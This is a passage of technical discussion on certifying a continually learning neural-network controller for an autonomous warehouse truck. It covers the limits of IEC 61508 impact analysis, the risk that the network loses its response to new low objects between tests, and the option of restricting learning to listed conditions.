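The impact assessment is another obstacle. The manufacturer can explain how a longer stopping distance affects the rest of the truck. But it can only report test results for a new version of the network, because it faces the same difficulty as with the impact analysis under IEC 61508.

An open environment widens the gap. Suppose the warehouse introduces knee-high delivery robots that the simulator doesn't include. During training, the network may have lost its response to low objects because the test never checked for it. A frozen network could have the same fault, but engineers could test it once when the robots arrive and rely on the result afterwards. The learning network could pass that test and lose the response the following week, unless somebody added the robots to the weekly simulation.

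The manufacturer could restrict the plan to listed floors, loads and types of traffic, and stop the learning whenever something new appears. This would fit the legal requirement that the machine stay within its defined task and space. But it would require a reliable way to recognise new situations, and the controller would stop adapting in unfamiliar conditions, where the manufacturer may have wanted it to learn.
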